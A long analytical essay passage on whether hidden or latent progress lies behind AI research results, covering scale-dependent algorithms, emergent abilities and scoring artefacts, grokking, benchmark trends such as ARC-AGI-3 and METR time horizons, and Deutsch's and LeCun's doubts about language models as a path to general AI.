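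|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.50 | 0.71 | About a thirtieth as much |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.25 | About the same |
| 1 billion | 0.126 | 0.089 | 31 times as much |
| 1 trillion | 0.063 | 0.032 | Nearly 1,000 times as much |

A researcher who has only a thousand units will find that the new method is worse and may reasonably drop it. If she publishes it anyway and somebody uses it successfully with a billion units twenty years later, her work was latent progress, even though her experiment suggested the method was worse.

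The new method's advantage grows from 31 times to nearly 1,000 between the last two rows, even though nobody improves the method. Someone who compared each year's models with the old method would report rapid algorithmic progress, while someone who used the new method as the baseline would report none. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect with real designs. As training runs grow, mixture-of-experts transformers improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

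The researcher could have protected herself by testing at several sizes. At 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, the new method's error is 59%, 42% and 26% higher than the old one's. From this trend, she would expect the new method to catch up at around a million units. She would still have to persuade a funder to pay for a hundred times more computing based on a trend across three tests in which the new method did worse.

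The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and transformers also cross, at about 10¹³ calculations, near the bottom of the range they tested. If each instruction counts as one calculation, the 1 MIPS computers that AI laboratories used until 1990 would have needed nearly four months to do that many. So even if someone had invented both designs by 1985 and found enough digital text, a comparison might have shown no advantage for the transformer. This inference is rough, because the curves may bend at such small sizes.

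When the transformer appeared in 2017, computers were already far past that point, and the design outperformed the alternatives in early tests. Even so, its importance was hard to see at first.

Training by reinforcement may be a better example of an idea that would have failed when tried too early. Ho suggests that using it to teach a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time. The training reinforces correct answers, so the model must sometimes produce one. In a thousand attempts, a model that solves one problem in ten will succeed about 100 times, but a model that solves one in a million will probably never succeed, leaving nothing to reinforce. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, thinks such training probably is scale-dependent but finds no conclusive evidence.

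Small experiments can also make bad ideas look good, so a poor result in a small test does not suggest that an idea will work at scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Careful filtering of training text may be one of these. Tillman cites a study in which filtering helped when computing power was scarce, but not filtering at all worked best when there was enough of it.

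### Methods, data and computing

Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he saw signs that methods were starting to contribute more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the question by combining publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. With 10¹⁹ calculations, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest methods gave a 3.7-fold gain.

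They think work on methods still mattered, mainly because it made larger training runs possible by stopping big networks from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small-scale tests don't show this benefit, just as a short test flight doesn't show the benefit of a larger fuel tank. They also suspect that clean data matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost any data.

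The replies to Gundlach's study disagree about how strong its evidence is. Ho accepts that scale-dependence is important but criticises the "heroic" extrapolation. He also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, which better data explains more easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large scales as conclusively shown, which seems too strong for experiments this small. It describes an extreme case in which better methods add nothing without enough computing. If researchers have methods good enough for a capability of 100 but computing for only 10, capability stays at 10, and further discoveries will not show until researchers have the computing to use them.

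Tillman used the paper's first version to estimate what the gain from better methods would have been with less computing. Between 2017 and 2025, the measured gain was about 21,400 times at the largest scale of each year. It would have been about 155 times if everyone had been limited to 10¹⁸ calculations. He thinks this comparison may still understate the importance of scale, because two other studies found that mixture-of-experts designs also gain more as computing grows.

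Gundlach estimates that at 10¹⁶ calculations, a decade of better methods gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better chips, which is good evidence for Moravec. More computing may also help people find better methods. Tillman argues that with today's computers even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, so researchers would hardly need good judgement to notice the improvement. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, claiming that most of the clever methods would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because people find them by trial and error.

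If that is right, we can't neatly divide the credit for progress between methods and machines, but the methods are still necessary. On the MIT figures, someone who kept using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more computing to match a transformer. The *Rosetta Stone* study estimates, with large uncertainty, that better methods and data would still have produced a little over half of the yearly improvement in the best models if computing had stayed fixed.

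One change of design, the transformer, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. This fits less well with Hanson's view that progress comes from many modest insights, and gives some support to the view that progress mostly has to wait for a few big ideas. However, the transformer drew on earlier inventions, so a big gain in efficiency can depend on many smaller advances.

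### Progress toward what?

All these studies measure how well a model predicts text or scores on benchmarks, so someone can accept every figure and still doubt that either is a step toward general AI. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that AI developers use the same scores both to judge their systems and to improve them, so capabilities can grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. A company that trains its models for particular tests will seem to have made more progress than it has. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical about fast progress, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

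Ho and colleagues offer some evidence that the improvement is broad. One number per model, combined with the difficulty of each benchmark, explains about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. If companies were only tuning their models to separate benchmarks, one number should predict scores much less well. But the benchmarks are weighted toward mathematics and reasoning, and cover only a small part of the work people do. They could also all omit the same ability, and Deutsch would say that none of them measures the ability to create new explanations.

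The method is also limited when the goal is something no machine has done. Researchers can measure how much less computing it now takes to match AlexNet because a machine has already reached that performance. For general AI, they would have to guess how much computing today's methods would need. Suppose the answer is 10³⁰ calculations and a laboratory can run 10²⁷. If better methods cut the computing needed at that scale by a factor of three each year, the laboratory will have enough in a little over six years without buying more chips. If they cut it by a factor of ten each year, it will take three years.

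But there may be no such number. Gundlach and colleagues note that their measure can break down when an old method stops improving, because then no amount of computing would let it match the new one. Deutsch believes that no amount of computing would let any existing method reach general AI. If he is right, making these methods three times as efficient each year brings general AI no closer.

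## Whether abrupt gains hide steady progress

If a program scores zero on a test for five years and 80% in the sixth, no one can tell from the scores alone whether the first five years contributed anything, and a research field can't be rerun to find out. Researchers can check this in a neural network by saving a copy at each stage of training and examining the copies later. There are many cases to study, because networks' scores on some tasks stay near chance for a long time and then rise steeply.

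### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores.

One example from Wei and colleagues is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while the computing used to train them rose by several factors of ten. The score then jumped at the model with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10²² calculations to train. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump, but only at 68 billion weights and about 10²³ calculations. The threshold therefore varies between families of models, and Wei and colleagues thought that better training data might lower it.

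In another of their cases, a flat score misled experts. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its training task might be at fault, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. More computing turned out to be enough, since Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much computing as GPT-3.

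### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer to a ten-step problem earns a mark only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

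| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model scores only if it gets all of them right. Raising its accuracy per step from 0.5 to 0.8 gives it three more correct steps on average but adds only 11 points to its score. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 gives it less than one more correct step on average but adds 55 points.

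A short test hides even more of the progress. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a ten-step problem about once in a thousand tries. On a test of 100 such problems it will most likely score zero, and an observer will conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having GPT-3 and closely related models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when only exact answers counted, but performance improved steadily with size when the same answers were marked by how many digits were wrong. After generating more test problems, they found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of the abilities other researchers had listed as emergent there appeared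 under two marking rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one that requires an exact match.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that mistakes are not independent. A model that doesn't know how to carry a digit will get several steps wrong together, so its perfect answers will be more common than the table suggests. But their experiments don't depend on assuming independence, and they show clearly that some of the best-known jumps hide steady improvement. Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact marking could hide such improvement. They also found that on six of the tasks, the models' loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was falling while their marks stayed near chance.

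Strict scoring can still be the right choice. If the correct payment is $1,234 and a program sends $8,234, only one digit is wrong, but the error is $7,000. Partial credit is a good way to look for latent progress here, but a poor way to decide whether to trust the program with a bank account. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the debate as moving from whether a measure is continuous to what its values mean for the task.

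### Jumps that better marking does not remove

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so success doesn't depend on getting several steps right in a row. Wei and colleagues had found jumps on such tests too. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring still hides information, because a model gets no credit until the right letter becomes its first choice. When they measured the probability that LaMDA models gave to the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

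On other tests, abrupt gains do not hide steady progress. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared saved copies of models on two large collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct answer stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, then rose. A measure of prediction error that Schaeffer's group had used began to fall at the same point. All-or-nothing marking does not explain these jumps, though the loss fell throughout.

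A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, fell, and then improved steadily. In an invented example, three models of increasing size score 30, 40 and 30 on the easy questions and 20, 10 and 20 on the hard ones. All three average 25, the score expected from guessing among four choices. A fourth, larger model scores 45 and 25, and the average jumps to 35. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict where the jump would come and how well models would do after it, which nobody could do from the average.

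Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some jumps are real changes inside the network. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that abrupt changes occur even in small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces jumps to changes in a transformer's attention. A model can abruptly learn to attend to the few words that matter for a task, and larger models learn such patterns sooner on average. The researchers brought out an ability before the model would have acquired it on its own by intervening on a few of the components that control attention. Most of what the ability required must therefore already have been in place.

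The same study supports the view that abrupt learning can produce smooth trends. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at different times, its overall loss will fall smoothly because each jump is too small to see in the total.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of sudden ability is stronger if the jump persists when the scoring, the set of questions and the prompt wording change, and if researchers can find the mechanism behind the jump. Few early claims went through all these checks. Schaeffer's explanation probably covers most of the jumps on long exact answers, but it does not explain why a model begins to attend to the right words when it does, or why some exam scores stay flat until the loss reaches a particular level.

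### A network that learned before it showed it

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a sudden gain in a network small enough to reverse-engineer. The network learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

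The model soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong, because it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this kind of delayed success grokking.

By examining the finished network's weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it added:

1. It turns the two numbers, *a* and *b*, into angles on a circle, which it stores as sines and cosines.
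2. It combines these, using standard formulas from trigonometry, to get the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer.

With a single frequency *k*, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. Deleting any of the five from its output made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else made it perform slightly better.

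Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could use the saved copies to measure two things that the test score had not shown. *Restricted loss* is the network's error after deleting everything in its output except the five frequencies and a constant. It measures how well the network would do using only its eventual method. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs after deleting only the five frequencies, and measures how well the network would do from memory.

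| Passes through the training pairs | Error on the test pairs | What the two measures show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls as the network memorises the answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, so the new method is replacing memory |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling while the network sheds what it had memorised |

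The network developed its method over about 8,000 passes, while its error on the test pairs barely changed. Someone who stopped the training after 9,000 passes would have reported that the network could only memorise.

But that person could not have used restricted loss to avoid the mistake, because the five frequencies it uses came from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, reports that researchers typically derive these measures by analysing the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures work only for this task and that they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

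### Finding three switches out of fifty

A flat score followed by a jump could also come from luck, if training searches at random until something works. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether training merely "stumbles in the dark" in this way.

One study used a problem called sparse parity. It is like having a row of 50 switches, three of which control a lamp that is on when an odd number of those three are up. A neural network is given many settings of the switches, along with whether the lamp is on for each, and has to learn to predict whether the lamp is on. There are 19,600 possible sets of three switches, and a guess with two of the right switches and one wrong one predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss. A partly correct answer therefore helps less here than in the example of a general AI with ten parts, where having nine of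 the parts already achieves something.

In most of the network designs that Barak and colleagues tried, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. Random guessing would have produced some early successes. If a million programs each guessed sets of three switches, about 51 would be right on the first try, but the researchers saw no successes near the start of a million training runs on a parity problem. How long a run took also depended mainly on the network's random starting weights, and much less on the particular training examples.

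Their explanation is that, in the cases they analysed, backpropagation calculates slightly larger slopes for the relevant switches than for the others from the beginning. The difference is at first too small to affect the predictions, but every step of training adds to it. They measured this hidden progress in two ways.

The first measure is the *Fourier gap*. Each switch is written as +1 or −1. The slope for a relevant switch depends on how strongly a function of the network's inputs correlates with the product of the other two relevant switches. The slope for an irrelevant switch depends on how strongly that function correlates with the product of that switch and all three relevant ones. The gap is the smallest amount by which the first kind of correlation exceeds the second, ignoring signs. Barak and colleagues found that the gap was large enough in practice to guide training, and that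 it tended to grow.

They also recorded the greatest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the long period when the error hardly changed, and it behaved differently in a network trained on meaningless labels.

Calculating the Fourier gap requires knowing which three switches matter, which is already the answer to the problem. Anyone can calculate how far the weights have moved, so that measure is a better model for detecting hidden progress on an unsolved problem. But Barak and colleagues chose it because they had worked out mathematically how training solves parity. Without that theory, a large movement in the weights would not be clear evidence of progress.

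They also proved that a simplified network spends nearly all its training time with an error above 49%. Their proof for a more ordinary network requires special starting weights and very large batches of examples, so it doesn't cover all the cases in which training worked. In the experiments, they counted a design as successful if it solved the problem in at least 5 of 25 attempts, using the best of four step sizes. The error of two designs fell steadily from the start. The method people use can therefore affect whether progress is visible, even when the problem and the test are the same.

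### One test and an average of many

The scores of leading AI systems in 2025 and 2026 show a similar contrast on a much larger scale. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30% in July, so the rise took more than one step but was still very fast.

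Some of the abruptness comes from the scoring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a program (*h*/*a*)² for each level it finishes, up to 115%, where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needs and *a* is the number the program needs. A program that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. According to *VISTA* (2026), an unfinished level scores zero and later levels count for more.

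If a program finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 0.5% would mean it took about 14 times as many actions as a person, and a score of 62.7% about 1.26 times as many. Its efficiency would have improved 11-fold while its score rose 125-fold.

ARC Prize had expected programs that could finish the games but needed far more exploration than people. It reports that the leading models instead show "a more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. Squaring efficiency exaggerates gradual gains, but it can't be the main reason for a jump in scores if most of the change comes from models starting to understand games they hadn't understood before.

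The rules also changed during the period. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that on 14 April ARC Prize replaced 15 of the public games with new versions and began comparing programs with the median person instead of the second-best one. If the second-best person needed 10 actions and the median person 15, a program's score would rise 2.25-fold without any improvement in the program. A change of that size could affect a comparison between two similar programs, but it is far too small to explain the rise since March.

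The surrounding software made a bigger difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software that controls a model's tools and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize published the results for both harnesses on the same day, so the difference is not progress over time. At the "low" reasoning setting, the model scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the second. An observer who saw only the 17.5% would have badly underestimated what the model could do with the second harness.

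Averages of many tests have risen much more evenly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows nothing like the leap on ARC-AGI-3, combines at least four test scores for each model, from more than three dozen tests, according to Epoch AI. Its scale is arbitrary, so only the distances between models are meaningful. Globaia, which republishes the data, explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. It rose 17 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year.

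Progress can be abrupt on individual tests and still be smooth on average. When a single ability improves steadily, the score on any one test may stay near zero while the questions are too hard, then rise quickly and level off near 100%. Scores on different tests rise at different times, so their average can rise smoothly. People also design new tests around what current systems can't do, so many tests start near zero and have room to jump.

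But a smooth index is weak evidence that every ability grows smoothly. If one test out of 40 rises by 62 points and the others don't change, a plain average rises by less than two points. Epoch's calculation is more complicated, but it also assigns each model one overall level, so it can hide a jump in one narrow ability.

Progress on the index sped up once. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, although the earliest figures are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. This new method seems to have sped up progress without causing a sudden jump in the average.

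A funder who looked only at ARC-AGI-3 scores in March 2026 could easily have thought that research was making no progress on unfamiliar problems. The index would have given her a reason to doubt this, but she could not have predicted from it that the ARC-AGI-3 score would pass 60% by September.

### Why a research field is different

The experiments show that a network can make hidden progress during training while its results stay poor. A field might do the same during decades of poor results, but the experiments don't show that poor results usually hide progress, because the researchers chose problems that they knew had solutions and studied networks that eventually found them.

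Nanda and colleagues also trained networks without weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights toward zero, and without any other method that has a similar effect. Those networks memorised the training pairs but never learned to add pairs they hadn't been trained on. For the first 9,000 passes, their test scores would have looked much like those of the networks that succeeded.

Backpropagation also gives training a direction that research lacks. A small enough step in that direction will reduce the loss. This guarantees progress only on the objective the builders chose, so a network can fit its training pairs perfectly without learning to add. Researchers trying to build a general AI have no agreed objective equivalent to the loss, and no way to calculate which project would bring them closer. Machine-translation researchers in the 1950s, for example, had no such calculation to show them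 that they should stop improving their dictionaries.

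## Whether today's systems count as progress toward general AI

By the autumn of 2026, language models were writing much of the software at the companies that built them and solving mathematical problems that most mathematicians couldn't solve. Critics who used to cite the models' poor results now have to explain these successes. Deutsch has long held that progress in AI is different from progress in general AI, but in 2025 he accepted a test that would convince him a machine had general intelligence.

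### The test Deutsch accepted

On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin to collect an award. According to Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, his host asked about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 works out quantum gravity, the theory physicists still need to fit gravity together with quantum mechanics. The model could also tell the story of how it did this, including which problems it was thinking about and why it chose to work on that one (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*). Its answers would still look like a language model's output. Asked whether that would be general AI, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes" (SlashGear,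 *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*).

The story matters to Deutsch as much as the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him saying that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations rather than turning a prompt into an output. On this view, a program that solves a problem someone else chose leaves out the most important part of thinking.

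Deutsch argued in 2012 that no behaviour could define general intelligence. He now accepts that some behaviour would at least be convincing evidence of it, and that the evidence could come from something that looks like a language model. He could still say that the crucial idea must have been added somewhere between today's models and GPT-8, in which case the earlier models might have contributed little.

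A language model can write a plausible account of reasoning it never did, so examiners would need records of the work as well as the account. The test also can't measure partial progress, because every system before the first one to pass will fail completely, as would almost every human. Windows Central raises the opposite worry, that a model might solve quantum gravity and still be poor at many other things.

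### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, whose network read zip codes in 1989, thinks the mistake is more recent. In a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that language models are "not a viable path" to systems with human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*). He had left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build an alternative. This alternative, called JEPA, is also a neural network, but it learns to predict an abstract description of what will happen next instead of the next word. If he is right, backpropagation and the other inventions behind neural networks were still progress.

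LeCun often supports his view with some arithmetic, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out.

1. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three bytes each, they come to somewhat less than 100 terabytes, and a person would need thousands of years to read them.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone.

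LeCun concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone. But the amount of visual data can't be what matters, because a child born blind receives almost none and still develops general intelligence. LeCun could reply that a blind child also touches things, moves around and learns what her actions do. That is a better argument, but it concerns the kind of experience a mind needs, not the amount of data. Companies also no longer train their leading models on text alone. They add pictures and use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where the model has to act.

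LeCun's evidence from robots is harder to answer. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he points out that no robot can do what a cat can do. He thinks a system must predict the consequences of its actions before it can act sensibly, and that language models can't do this. Predicting the next item works for language because words are discrete, he says, but fails on the continuous, noisy data from cameras.

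*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online in October 2026. They claim that a small model given good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If other researchers confirm this, it will be good evidence that size can't make up for the wrong training. It would show that language models are an inefficient way to learn about the physical world, but not that they can never do so.

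LeCun seems to move between these two claims. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports him saying in June that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, an account of the same conversation, he says there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. The difference matters because every improvement along a slow path brings human-level intelligence closer.

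### Lists of unsolved problems

Other critics name several missing abilities instead of one missing idea. Their lists usually include continual learning, data efficiency, reliability, coping with unfamiliar situations, learning from video, and planning a task that contains smaller tasks.

Continual learning means learning on the job. A company normally trains a model, then releases it with its weights fixed. The model can use notes and earlier parts of a conversation, but its weights don't change as it works. It is like an employee who forgets everything overnight and depends on what she wrote down the day before. Data efficiency means learning from few examples. A child can recognise a new animal after seeing one picture, while a neural network trained from scratch may need hundreds.

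This second complaint is in tension with LeCun's calculation. A language model needs far more words than a child does, but LeCun's four-year-old has taken in as many bytes of data as the model, so people may not be such efficient learners.

A list of problems is more useful to a funder than a single missing idea because researchers can work on the problems separately. Solving two of the six would be latent progress even if general AI needed all of them. Critics can also be wrong about one problem and right about the rest. After the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, it is hard to believe that language models have made no progress on handling unfamiliar situations, as some have claimed about all six problems. The claim is easier to defend for continual learning.

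### What the systems have done

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of mathematical problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high for it to distinguish between them.

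Between the two scores, in June 2026, Epoch released a new version of the test that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The changes make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that could solve all the others would have scored 58%.

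Deutsch and LeCun can both keep their views despite this result. Deutsch can treat the problems like chess, because other people chose them and the answers can be checked. LeCun expects language models to do well in mathematics, law and programming, where he thinks language supports reasoning. But if solving nearly all of these problems isn't evidence of progress toward general AI, the failure to solve nearly all of them in 2025 wasn't evidence against such progress.

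METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
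| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates from other organisations put the doubling time at about four months. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours, including the one in the last row, as unreliable because its test has too few tasks that long.

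A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted to work unattended for 12 hours. Suppose a project consists of five tasks of that length, and the model has an even chance of completing each one. If nobody corrects its mistakes, it will finish the project about once in 32 attempts. Most of METR's tasks also involve software and have a clear definition of success, which much human work lacks.

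Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, using an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome.

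Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. But they are also the people most likely to notice when an answer misses the point. The result suggests that agents can carry out a research project and still lack the judgement to reach a worthwhile conclusion. Someone who believes general AI requires a missing idea would expect this, but so would Goertzel, since a system with most of its parts might show the same weakness.

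### What would change people's minds

Deutsch has said that a system that produced a theory of quantum gravity would convince him, but a funder might wait decades for that. LeCun's remarks suggest a more practical test. If a robot built around a language model could find its way through an unfamiliar house, jump onto a shelf and recover from a slip as well as a cat does, he would have to give up his main example. Agents that complete long software tasks already count against his claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions, though he could answer that a computer is an unusually orderly environment.

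People who think that language models are on the right path have made predictions that could fail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that, if the trend continues, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A missed date would prove little by itself, as Moravec's forecasts showed. But if spending and computing power kept growing for several years while language models stopped improving, people who favor this path should become much less confident. They should also worry if LeCun's small models began to beat language models at language as well as at understanding the physical world.

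Researchers could get an answer sooner by repeating the Kirgis study every year with, say, 50 new questions. If models lack an essential idea, the original researchers should go on rejecting nearly all the results, however good the engineering gets, so a rise from none accepted to 20 out of 50 would count against that view. If current methods only need further development, the share of accepted results should rise, and five years at zero would count against that view. Deutsch could still object that the agents had not chosen the questions, so the study would test LeCun's view better than Deutsch's.

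### Whether a wrong path can still help

Even if LeCun is right that language models will never become general AI, they could still bring it closer. AlexNet's success with photographs helped create a market for faster chips, and language models have created a far bigger one. Researchers can use those chips to train other kinds of neural network. They can also use language models to write code for other approaches to AI.

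The money may matter as much. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including the chip maker Nvidia, which has earned a fortune from the language models LeCun criticises. A new company with no product probably could not have raised so much if investors had not first come to see AI as valuable because of chatbots.

But LeCun's career also illustrates the harm. Observer reports that AMI began as a project inside Meta's research laboratory, where the company's leaders supported it. When Meta shifted its priorities toward catching up with competitors, the laboratory became less suitable for the project, and LeCun left. He complains that the big companies poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying anything different. According to a summary by NYU (2026), he thinks the emphasis on language models risks stalling progress toward genuinely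 intelligent systems.

Whether the boom draws talent away from better ideas depends on how much it enlarges the field. Suppose there would have been 1,000 AI researchers without it, with 50 of them on the right path. With the boom there are 20,000, with 200 on the right path. That is four times as many people, even though their share has fallen from 5% to 1%. If the field had only doubled, the same 1% would be just 20 people, and the boom would have done harm.

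A boom can also hurt research when it ends. In April 2026, LeCun said that investors had put hundreds of billions into an industry that counts on language models reaching human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). If the models fall short, investors may stop funding other kinds of AI too. When the expert-systems boom ended in the late 1980s, funding also became scarce for much other AI research.

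### Turing's atomic pile

Language models could also help build general AI by doing AI research themselves. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing discussed the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He wrote that a person might put an idea into a machine, which would respond and then fall silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

Turing then compared a mind to an atomic pile, as Yudkowsky later did with self-improving AI. In a pile below the critical size, a disturbance from outside dies away. Turing thought most human minds are like this, and produce on average less than one new idea for each idea they receive. A few are above the critical size, and a single idea can lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same.

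The comparison also works for a whole field. Suppose each advance in AI leads, through the help that AI gives to researchers, to *k* further advances on average. Each of those leads to *k* more. If *k* is less than 1, one advance made by people alone produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

If the total is *S*, everything after the first advance is the whole series multiplied by *k*, so *S* = 1 + *kS*, which gives *S* = 1/(1 − *k*).

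| *k* | Total advances for each one made by people alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

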